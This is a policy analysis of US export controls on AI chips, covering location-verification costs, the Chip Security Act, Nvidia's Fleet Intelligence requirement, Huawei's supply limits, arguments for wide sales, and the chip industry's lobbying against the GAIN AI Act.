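
The technical cost of location checks is small. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if spread over 1 million chips. IAPS had earlier put the cost of a software-only scheme below $1 million for several years. Even the highest estimate is about 0.04 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip each year. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and inspections to follow up leads would add to the cost of the servers.

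Lost customers could cost the seller far more than the checks. In the hypothetical order, a seller with spare chips earns $22,500 on each one. If one buyer in 1,800 went elsewhere because of the tracking, the seller would lose as much as a year of checks would cost at the highest estimate. A buyer might worry that a foreign government could learn how many chips the buyer has, or that a system that locates chips now could later disable them.

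These worries hurt a seller most if its competitors have no location check. Suppose, using invented figures, that two sellers each earn $10 billion a year from foreign customers, and a check costs each of them $100 million. If only one seller introduces it, customers worth $2 billion in profit move to the other, and the government doesn't ease its export licensing, since smugglers can still buy from the seller without the check. If both introduce it, those customers stay, and the government eases licensing because it trusts the chips more, which is worth $1 billion to each seller.

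| Annual profit ($bn) | B has no check | B has a check |
|---|---|---|
| A has no check | A 10.0, B 10.0 | A 12.0, B 7.9 |
| A has a check | A 7.9, B 12.0 | A 10.9, B 10.9 |

If B has no check, A earns 10.0 without one and 7.9 with one. If B has a check, A earns 12.0 without one and 10.9 with one. A therefore earns more without a check whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Without a law, both skip the check and earn 10.0, although both would earn 10.9 if they introduced checks together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring both sellers to have checks solves it, so a company can sensibly refuse to add a check alone and still accept a mandate.

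A foreign rival that the law doesn't reach weakens this reasoning, because customers who dislike tracking can leave both A and B. If the rival takes $1.5 billion of profit from each, each earns only $9.4 billion under the mandate, less than with no checks at all. A and B gain from the mandate as long as the rival takes less than $0.9 billion from each. The obvious candidate is Huawei, the Chinese company whose chips Transformer describes as far behind American ones in quality and scale. The danger to American sellers will grow if Huawei catches up.

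Easier licensing is just as important to the result. Without it, the mandate leaves each seller with 9.9, slightly worse than no mandate. IAPS hoped that location checks would reduce the need for bans on whole countries. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies could seek advance approval for data centres, but they had to be able to verify that chips stayed in the intended country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS expressly allowed them to use delay checks. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it added licence requirements instead of easing them.

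In the table, a customer who leaves counts as a lost sale. But a seller with more orders than chips can sell to the next buyer instead, so acting alone costs it much less. Nvidia has been in roughly this position with its newest chips since late 2025. Its large market share also helps, because smaller rivals could not supply everyone who wanted to leave.

### The dispute over backdoors

Chinese customers had the most obvious reason to fear an American tracking system, and they were still important to Nvidia in 2025. Reuters reported that Nvidia earned $17 billion in revenue from China, or 13 per cent of its total, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

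In July 2025 the White House called for the government to explore location verification for AI chips. At the end of the month, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, the chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's concerns included American efforts on location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). A few days later, a senior US official confirmed that Washington was discussing software or hardware changes to track chips' locations.

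Nvidia replied to its critics in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr, argued that a secret backdoor is always a dangerous weakness, even if well-intentioned.

Reber's argument is strong against a kill switch, since anyone who gained control of the switch could use it, but much weaker against a location check. In a location check, the chip sends a signed reply to a timed signal. This exchange need not be secret, gives nobody access to the customer's data and cannot stop the chip. Four months after the summons, Nvidia was itself demonstrating software that did something similar.

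Buyers who accept chips that report their location still have some reason to worry that Congress might later want stricter controls. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who supports location checks, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

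### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Members of both parties, including Foster, sponsored a House version. The original bill gave the government 180 days to put its requirements into effect.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Chipmakers would also have to pass on credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

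The committee defines a mechanism broadly, covering software, firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions), hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department could therefore carry out the law without any delay checks. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for the inspectors. That seems a fair criticism, because an audit on a known date is a weaker check than a signal that can arrive on any day.

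The bill's supporters argue that it rules out the features Nvidia warned about. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device work only in certain places). The fund describes this as a prohibition, but the clause would not stop a company from adding such a mechanism or a later law from requiring one.

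The chip industry has opposed the bill from early on. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade body whose members include Nvidia, joined a letter in July 2025 that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the SIA called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of what Nvidia said in private. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

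Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only named witness, so his story alone would be weak evidence. But it is consistent with the software Nvidia demonstrated in 2025 and later released. The SIA's statement could be true of other companies, since the SIA represents many chipmakers and some of their products may lack the keys that Nvidia builds in. But Foster's account undermines the idea that Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, saw no way to do it. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods that could be in use within about a year, which is the bill's deadline.

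The chipmakers' association fought the bill, although the two-seller table suggests that chipmakers might welcome a law that binds all of them. They may not have expected easier licensing in return, or they may have feared losing customers to Huawei. Location checks also remove the advantage a seller gets from not asking where its chips end up. If a check places a chip in Shenzhen, the seller knows the chip was diverted, has to report it under the bill, and can no longer treat the customer's next order as routine.

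By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which would still leave the Commerce Department a wide choice.

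### The requirement of 30 November 2026

Nvidia began requiring some customers to use Fleet Intelligence before Congress acted. In November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so Nvidia could offer this access to companies in return for accepting the software.

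On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. It said customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that Nvidia would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate.

Some buyers may see the software as an advantage. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that supplies servers in Malaysia. He worried that the new export rules would slow down honest customers, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS has not promised that using the software will make a licence more likely.

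Nvidia reported that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not explain how the software would establish a chip's location. The announcement also did not say whether the requirement covers chips that neoclouds already own, including the H100s and H200s for which the software offers no attestation, or whether Nvidia or BIS would see the location data directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive such data from every customer, so a neocloud might be able to decide what the auditors see.

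The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds, even those that run data centres abroad, or to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. A front company could avoid it by posing as a manufacturer or research institute instead of a neocloud.

According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that refuse. The obvious penalty would be to stop supplying them, which Nvidia will find harder once the shortage ends.

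## The argument that selling widely makes the seller's country safer

Refusing a customer costs Nvidia money, and the company and its supporters argue that it also makes the United States less safe. In his statement to the Senate, Huang said the country is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in a television interview in July 2025. He said the idea was to sell the Chinese enough that their developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them.

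The argument has four premises:

1. Buyers who can't get American chips will buy someone else's.
2. Those purchases build up a rival chip industry and its software.
3. A country that depends on American chips gives the United States influence over it.
4. Revenue from wide sales pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the buyer also gets the chips, and the benefits have to outweigh any harm the buyer does with them. Senator Warren starts her objection with that harm, saying in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) that she had met no American who wanted to "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us".

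The argument is also only about rivalry between countries. A reckless laboratory is no safer for using American chips.

### Do refused buyers buy other chips?

Sales in China appear to fit the first premise well. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, give figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose by about 5 per cent, to 2.0 million, so other suppliers more than made up for the fall in the number of Nvidia chips.

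They did not necessarily replace the computing power. The specifications in the table come from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The Ascend chips are Huawei's, and the R200 is from Nvidia's Rubin generation.

| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
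| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | about 2,000 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17,500 | 19.2 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 38.4 |

(Tom's Hardware lists 4,000 for the H200, apparently counting sparsity. The H100's TPP of 15,832, which the H200 shares, gives 15,832 ÷ 8 = 1,979.)

The chip Huawei plans for early 2027 matches the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia released more than three years earlier and is about a ninth as fast as the R200. Its memory bandwidth is twice the H200's and half the R200's. Bandwidth matters most for running finished models, so Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in inference than in training. The figures for the later Ascend chips come from plans rather than measurements.

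Chinese laboratories seem to choose their chips accordingly. They still train mostly on Nvidia's chips but increasingly run the finished models on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

Prices also suggest that Chinese chips are not a full substitute. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October 2026. That is over $110,000 per chip and about three times the price a year earlier. Few companies would pay that much if they could get something as good from Huawei. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a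 weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow.

Chinese AI companies complain about a lack of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing power than the leading American models. When the remote-access rule came out in November 2026, Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. These companies have a reason to exaggerate, since they want the controls lifted, but DeepSeek had little to gain from admitting a weakness in its own model.

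### A rival with nothing left to sell

A buyer who is refused chips can switch to Huawei only if Huawei has chips to sell, and in 2026 it had too few. According to Tom's Hardware, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China". Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent.

The effect of an American refusal depends on this shortage, much as the cost of a refusal to Nvidia depends on whether Nvidia has sold out. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips in a year and would buy 500,000 of them from Nvidia if they could:

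Chinese makers can produce 2 million: China gets 2.5 million chips with Nvidia's sales and 2 million without them

Chinese makers can produce 4 million: China gets 3 million chips either way

In the first case, Chinese makers sell everything they produce regardless, so Nvidia's sales take nothing from them and add to China's computing power. In the second case, refusing the sales gives Nvidia's competitors 500,000 sales and denies China only the difference in quality. The evidence from 2026 fits the first case far better.

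Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this objection most forcefully in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He estimated that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If he is even roughly right, Huawei can't replace Nvidia in China, let alone in the rest of the world. Xu said Huawei supplies limited volumes to a few countries abroad and has no plans for full international expansion. So for now, a neocloud in Brazil that waits months for an American licence is more likely to go without chips, or rent from an American cloud company, than to buy from Huawei.

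Nvidia's supporters can reply that the shortage is temporary. Xu expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's perhaps later, according to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will hold 86 per cent of their home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. If a seller waits until Huawei has spare chips, its former customers may already have rewritten their software for other chips.

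### Would more Nvidia sales slow Huawei down?

Customers bring a chipmaker programmers as well as money, as Nvidia found with CUDA. Software was long the main reason Chinese companies avoided Chinese chips, and if these companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to help improve the software for Chinese ones.

There are signs that this is happening. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, says leading Chinese laboratories care less about CUDA than they did two years ago. Huxiu reports his explanation that new programming languages and compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a chip) are closing the gap. Liao is promoting Huawei's chips, so his claim alone is weak evidence. A better test will come in 2027, when Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training models on the Ascend 950DT. Huawei (2026) acknowledged in September that its large systems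 for training were still being tested.

But Huawei's output is limited by chip manufacturing and memory supply, not by software or customers. US controls keep it from using TSMC's most advanced factories, and its supplier SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has struggled to expand production of chips at the 7-nanometre level, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States has also cut Chinese chipmakers off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei now designs its own memory but has revealed little about how much it can produce. A Huawei-backed start-up has built a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine, but analysts whom 田 cites think it will take years to reach ASML's standard of mass production.

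Extra revenue can help with all of this, but slowly. Over the next few years, the number of chips Huawei can make probably depends more on controls on chipmaking machines and memory than on whether Nvidia's chips are available. This weakens both the case for selling chips and the case against it, because a government could in principle allow chip sales to a rival and still refuse it the machines to make its own.

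Nvidia's sales could hold Huawei back only if Chinese officials allowed them, and the officials have chosen not to. The Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying an Nvidia graphics chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. When the United States began to license H200 exports to China, Chinese regulators held up most of the imports.

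The restrictions have been selective. The Information, cited by CNA, reported that in July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in the summer, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

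Under this policy, Nvidia's sales mainly meet demand that Chinese chips can't. Chinese laboratories get American chips for training, Huawei's weakest area, while Huawei keeps a protected market for inference, where it is strongest. This is close to the worst combination for the United States, because the sales add to Chinese computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

Nvidia's supporters can fairly reply that Beijing's policy is partly a response to American controls. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Xu tied Huawei's strategy directly to the danger that others would decide whether China may buy chips. He concluded that China has to aim for complete self-sufficiency.

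That ambition predates the controls. China's industrial plan "Made in China 2025" dates from 2015, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019, three years before the first US controls on AI chips. But Chinese companies still bought mostly from Nvidia when they could choose freely, and the controls probably sped up the move to Chinese chips by giving them a reason to switch. The argument for selling to China is therefore stronger as a criticism of the 2022 controls than as advice for 2026, because China kept its market mostly closed to the H200 even after the United States allowed its sale there.

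### Influence that is costly to use

If a country runs its hospitals, banks and armed forces on American chips, the United States could threaten to withhold the next generation. The difficulty is that a threat gives the country a reason to find another supplier. Suppose it would lose $20 billion if the United States cut it off, and could protect itself by spending $4 billion on an alternative. The alternative is worth building if:

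probability of a cut-off > $4 billion ÷ $20 billion = 20 per cent

If a buying country's leaders put the chance of an American cutoff at 10 per cent, they keep buying American chips. If the United States threatens a cutoff over some other dispute and their estimate rises to 30 per cent, they start building their own. The United States might get its way once and then lose the market over the following years. If it never makes a threat, it keeps the market but gets little from the country's dependence.

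Lutnick's remark showed that saying the sales are meant to make Chinese buyers dependent can put those sales at risk. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders had found his comments insulting, and that regulators then began to discourage purchases of the H20.

A supplier can nevertheless keep its influence after using it if an alternative takes long enough to build. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and motors. It restricted shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan gradually cut the share it bought from China from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. Fifteen years after the dispute, China still had enough of the market that new export rules helped it obtain concessions from Washington, including the one-year suspension of the American rule on companies half owned by listed parties. American chips are probably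 at least as hard to replace as refined rare earths.

Selling chips does give the seller's country influence over buyers who have no good alternative, but this influence works better for modest demands than for large ones. A government that wants Nvidia's newest chips may well agree to inspect data centres or require export permits, as Malaysia did in 2025, because this is much easier than building its own chips. It will not give up something it considers vital, such as a territorial claim, if it expects another demand to follow. BIS now makes a modest demand of roughly this kind when it considers a country's own export controls in its licence decisions.

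A government has this kind of influence only if it is willing to refuse sales. If it approved every sale, it would have nothing to offer in return for better checks. The argument from dependence therefore supports selling on conditions, which a licence allows, more than selling to everyone.

If influence were the main aim, the United States would want foreign customers to rent chips from American companies, because a cloud company can end a rental but a seller can't take back a chip. It would be less keen on sales to local neoclouds, which Nvidia has been financing.

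Huang argues that if the whole world develops AI on American chips and software, American companies will set the technical standards and researchers everywhere will build on their work. This version of the argument doesn't depend on threats. The benefit is plausible and has clearly helped Nvidia, but its value for security is hard to determine. Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's chips and CUDA for a decade, and Huang gives no example in his statement of a decision in China that this changed to America's advantage.

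### Revenue and research

The claim that Chinese sales pay for research looks convincing for the year to January 2025. Nvidia's revenue in China was $17 billion. At its average gross margin of 75 per cent, that left $12.8 billion after the cost of making the chips, nearly as much as its research budget of $12.9 billion for the year.

The comparison is misleading, because any other $17 billion of sales would have paid for the same research. What matters is whether Nvidia would have spent less on research without China. Since then, its other sales have grown so much that this seems very unlikely. In the quarter to July 2026, its gross profit was about $72 billion. The gap between its gross margin and its operating margin was about 9 percentage points, so research and all other running costs together came to:

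9 per cent × $96.2 billion = about $8.7 billion

Nvidia's gross profit was more than eight times its running costs, which include research. Licensed sales of Hopper chips to China contributed at most $0.7 billion of that gross profit, and about $1.8 billion in the following quarter.

Nvidia also had nearly $50 billion to invest in AI laboratories, so it is not short of money for research. It may be short of engineers or factory capacity, but sales to China don't provide either. When factory capacity is short, those sales use up capacity that could serve other customers.

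Huang's estimate of $50 billion a year in possible Chinese sales is the strongest figure in favour of selling to China. Those sales would have brought in around $37 billion of gross profit before the government's 25 per cent share, enough to cover all of Nvidia's running costs at the July rate. The estimate isn't absurd, since the 3 million graphics cards that Chinese companies ordered had a total list price of over $35 billion. But orders don't always lead to deliveries, and Nvidia's other customers already pay for its research.

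Sellers have two better replies. One is that each generation of chips costs more to design, and in the long run a company that permanently loses a large market has to recover that cost from fewer customers. The loss would matter in a slump, and it probably matters sooner to AMD, which sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

The other is that when Chinese companies buy Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, the money helps pay for Huawei's research on the next generation. But Huawei already spent about 180 billion yuan ($25 billion) on research across all its products in 2024, including phones and telecoms equipment, so it did not need the recent boom in AI chips to get started. And as long as it sells every chip it can make, more competition from Nvidia would cut its revenue only by forcing down its prices. The 60 per cent price rise suggests they have some room to fall.

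Much of Nvidia's growth comes from sales to hundreds of companies in dozens of countries that are not under an arms embargo. A control that shut off most of those markets, as the AI Diffusion Rule's country caps might have done, could eventually reduce research. The premise about revenue is therefore a better argument against broad controls than against controls on China.

### Wide access as a good in itself

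Some people favour wide sales for reasons unrelated to America's lead. One is that computing power is very unevenly spread. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. A country without any has to rent computing power from abroad, usually from an American or Chinese company, and accept that company's prices and conditions. Another reason is that researchers outside the big companies need chips to check what those companies say about their models. Huang told senators that open models help researchers study and improve AI, including its safety, but a researcher still needs computing power to run one.

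Another danger is that a few companies could control most of the world's computing power, and with it a technology that many others depend on. Sastry and colleagues warned that governing AI through computing power could itself concentrate power if officials or favoured companies decided who may use computing resources.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about American leadership. If the world's AI runs on American technology, one American company designs most of the chips, and a customer who falls out with it has few other suppliers. A second supplier is good for competition, even if it is Chinese. In Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), David Wang presents the company's systems this way, as "a new option for the world". Huang also told the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them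 than any other country, which is a reasonable aim for American policy but the opposite of equal access.

Wide sales also do not by themselves get chips to those who have least. Hyperscalers buy more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products. During a shortage, a university that wants 64 chips competes with companies that order 100,000. Lifting every export control would put more rich buyers ahead of the university in the queue. Public computing centres and subsidised rentals, such as the American pilot scheme that gives academics free computing time, would help the university more.

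### Which controls threaten wide access

Country-based controls limit wide access the most. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made companies in most of the world compete for a national allowance. The licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries has a similar fault on a smaller scale, because its exemption for American companies will probably give the largest American companies control of more of those countries' computing power.

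Customer checks can burden small buyers because part of the cost of a check is the same for any size of order. If a check costs $10,000, it adds 4 per cent to the price of an eight-chip server at $30,000 a chip, but only 0.03 per cent to the price of 1,000 chips. A simpler check for small orders would solve most of the problem, but it would also make it easier to smuggle chips a few at a time.

The worldwide limit on remote access barely affects researchers or poorer countries, because it counts only access by companies from China and the other embargoed countries. A university in Kenya can rent as many chips as it can afford. A Chinese research group that rents 100 H100s is well below the limit, although larger Chinese customers might already have used up the data centre's allowance.

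Location checks add too little to the cost of a chip to keep anyone from buying it. Remote off-switches and expiring licences are a much greater threat to buyers, because a foreign government or company could use them to cut off access to the chips in a dispute. Small countries without their own chip industry have the most to fear from them.

Controls on dangerous use by anyone would need to cover only very large projects, so they would affect almost no researchers. But they could reduce competition. If only laboratories with a government permit could connect 100,000 chips, companies that already had permits would be protected from newcomers. Clear permit conditions that any company could meet would reduce this risk but not remove it, because meeting them would cost a start-up more relative to its size.

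Concern for wide access is therefore a reason to exempt small buyers and to treat local and American companies alike. It gives very little support to the sales that sellers and governments have argued about most. Selling 100,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are among the richest technology companies in the world, would not improve a Nairobi laboratory's access to chips.

### One year behind and five years behind

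The premises about American leadership can't all be strong at once. Suppose a rival has plenty of chips to sell, and they are as good as America's were one year ago. Nvidia's 8-bit speed rose almost ninefold in the three years between the H200 and the R200, roughly doubling every year. A buyer that the United States refuses 1,000 chips would therefore need about 2,000 of the rival's to match their speed. If the rival were five years behind, the buyer would need about 32,000, which is 1,000 doubled five times.

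| | Rival one year behind | Rival five years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chips that replace 1,000 American ones | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Electricity at 1.25 kilowatts per chip | 2.5 megawatts | 40 megawatts |
| Can refused buyers switch? | Easily | Only for smaller projects |
| Does a refusal strengthen the rival? | Yes, and soon | Yes, but from far behind |
| American influence over buyers | Weak | Strong |
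| Could extra research money decide who leads? | Possibly | Hardly |

If the rival chipmaker is one year behind, refusing a sale achieves little. The buyer turns to the rival's chips, spends more on electricity and gets nearly the same work done. The rival gets the money, and a few billion dollars of research might decide who leads next year. The case for selling is strongest in this situation, but American influence is weak because a buyer that can switch so easily has little to fear from being cut off.

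With the rival five years behind, a buyer that is refused chips can't easily replace them. Connecting 32,000 slow chips for a single training run is a hard engineering problem, even where there is enough electricity. Refusing to sell therefore denies the buyer something important, and the United States has real influence over it. The money that sales provide for research matters little, because the lead is safe for years.

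The claim that refused buyers will go elsewhere and the claim that they will remain dependent therefore undermine each other. Sellers can try to reconcile them by arguing that selling while the rival is five years behind prevents it from ever getting to one year behind. This is the most persuasive form of the argument, and it depends almost entirely on whether sales to a country hold back that country's own chip industry. If they don't, the seller's country gives away its advantage when that advantage is greatest.

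In late 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950DT was about four years behind Nvidia's newest chip in arithmetic speed, assuming that speed doubles every year. The gap in memory bandwidth was smaller, but Huawei made so few chips that China was much further behind in total computing power than in the performance of each chip. Beijing was protecting Huawei's market and Huawei was selling everything it made, so more American sales would have done little to slow it. They would slow it more if Huawei had chips to spare and Beijing let Chinese companies choose freely between those and Nvidia's. In a country like Malaysia, where companies can already choose, only the first condition would have to be met.

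## How sellers influence the rules, and what changed Nvidia's conduct in late 2026

Whether officials accept the case for selling chips widely depends partly on who lobbies them. Nvidia can pay lawyers and lobbyists to make that case all year, while most of the people a misused chip might hurt don't know they have anything at stake.

### Many small losses and one large one

The American economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a political fight, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The problem is worst in large groups, where one person's effort makes no visible difference. In a small group, one member may gain so much from winning that doing all the work alone is worthwhile.

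Suppose a control would cost a chip seller $1 billion in profit and spare 340 million Americans a total of $5 billion in expected harm. The control is worth having, but each American gains only about $15 from it, which hardly justifies the time needed to understand the control. The seller could spend $100 million fighting it and still be $900 million better off if it won.

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler added that politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply, and that in return the industry often gets the rules it wants. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farms had many lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances, on which they faced less competition from lorries.

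Stigler wrote mainly about rules that protect an industry, whereas export controls mostly burden one. Applied to AI chips, his theory predicts that Nvidia will spend more on influencing the rules as they threaten more of its sales, and that it will do best on technical questions few voters follow. The theory also predicts that Nvidia will lose mainly when the public pays attention or when other large companies want what it opposes, and that any rules that pass will contain clauses that suit those other companies.

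### What Nvidia spends in Washington

Nvidia's declared spending on federal lobbying rose from $90,000 in 2022, the year of the first chip controls, to nearly $5 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The number of its lobbyists rose from four to 34. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counts about $6 million for 2025 and about the same amount for the first nine months of 2026. Companies can choose between two legal definitions of lobbying when they file, so comparisons between companies are inexact.

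The growth in lobbying fits the theory, but the amounts are small. Business Standard's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026) reports that Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, Amazon more than $17 million and Google more than $13 million. Nvidia earned $5 million in revenue about every twelve minutes that fiscal year. Its licensed China sales in the quarter to October 2026 earned at most $1.2 billion after the government's 25 per cent share. If $5 million of lobbying raised the chance of keeping one such quarter's sales by half a percentage point, it paid for itself.

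The lobbying filings also leave out much of what a company can do to influence the rules. According to Hendrix's transcript of the December hearing, Senator Warren said that Jensen Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million for a White House ballroom. If her figures are right, the sums total more than five times Nvidia's declared spending on lobbying for 2025. The filings don't put a dollar value on Huang's own meetings with the president either.

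Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a declared lobbying expense does not show that the money changed any decision. Some of the money clearly had little effect. The Semiconductor Industry Association's political fund gave $2,500 to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban H200 sales to China.

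### The GAIN AI Act

The clearest contest was over U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to put American buyers first. Before selling AI chips to a buyer from China or another country of concern, a seller would have had to offer them publicly to American customers for at least 15 business days. An American company that asked for some of the chips and took real steps to complete the purchase would have had priority.

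The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, and that it could not foresee the sale causing one in the next twelve months. Without the certificate, BIS would have had to refuse the licence. Nvidia could hardly have signed the certificate while it was sold out, because the bill counted statements to investors as evidence of what a seller could foresee, and Nvidia was telling investors that demand exceeded supply. Its lawyers might have argued that an H200 and a Rubin chip are not comparable products. Unless that argument succeeded, the bill, which was about giving American buyers priority, would have worked as a ban on these sales for as long as the shortage lasted.

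In September 2025 the White House adviser on AI, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate nevertheless passed it in October as part of the annual defence bill, but the House version of the bill had no similar measure. In early December Huang met Trump and told reporters that the act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule, as TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports. The defence bill's final text of 7 December left out the act.

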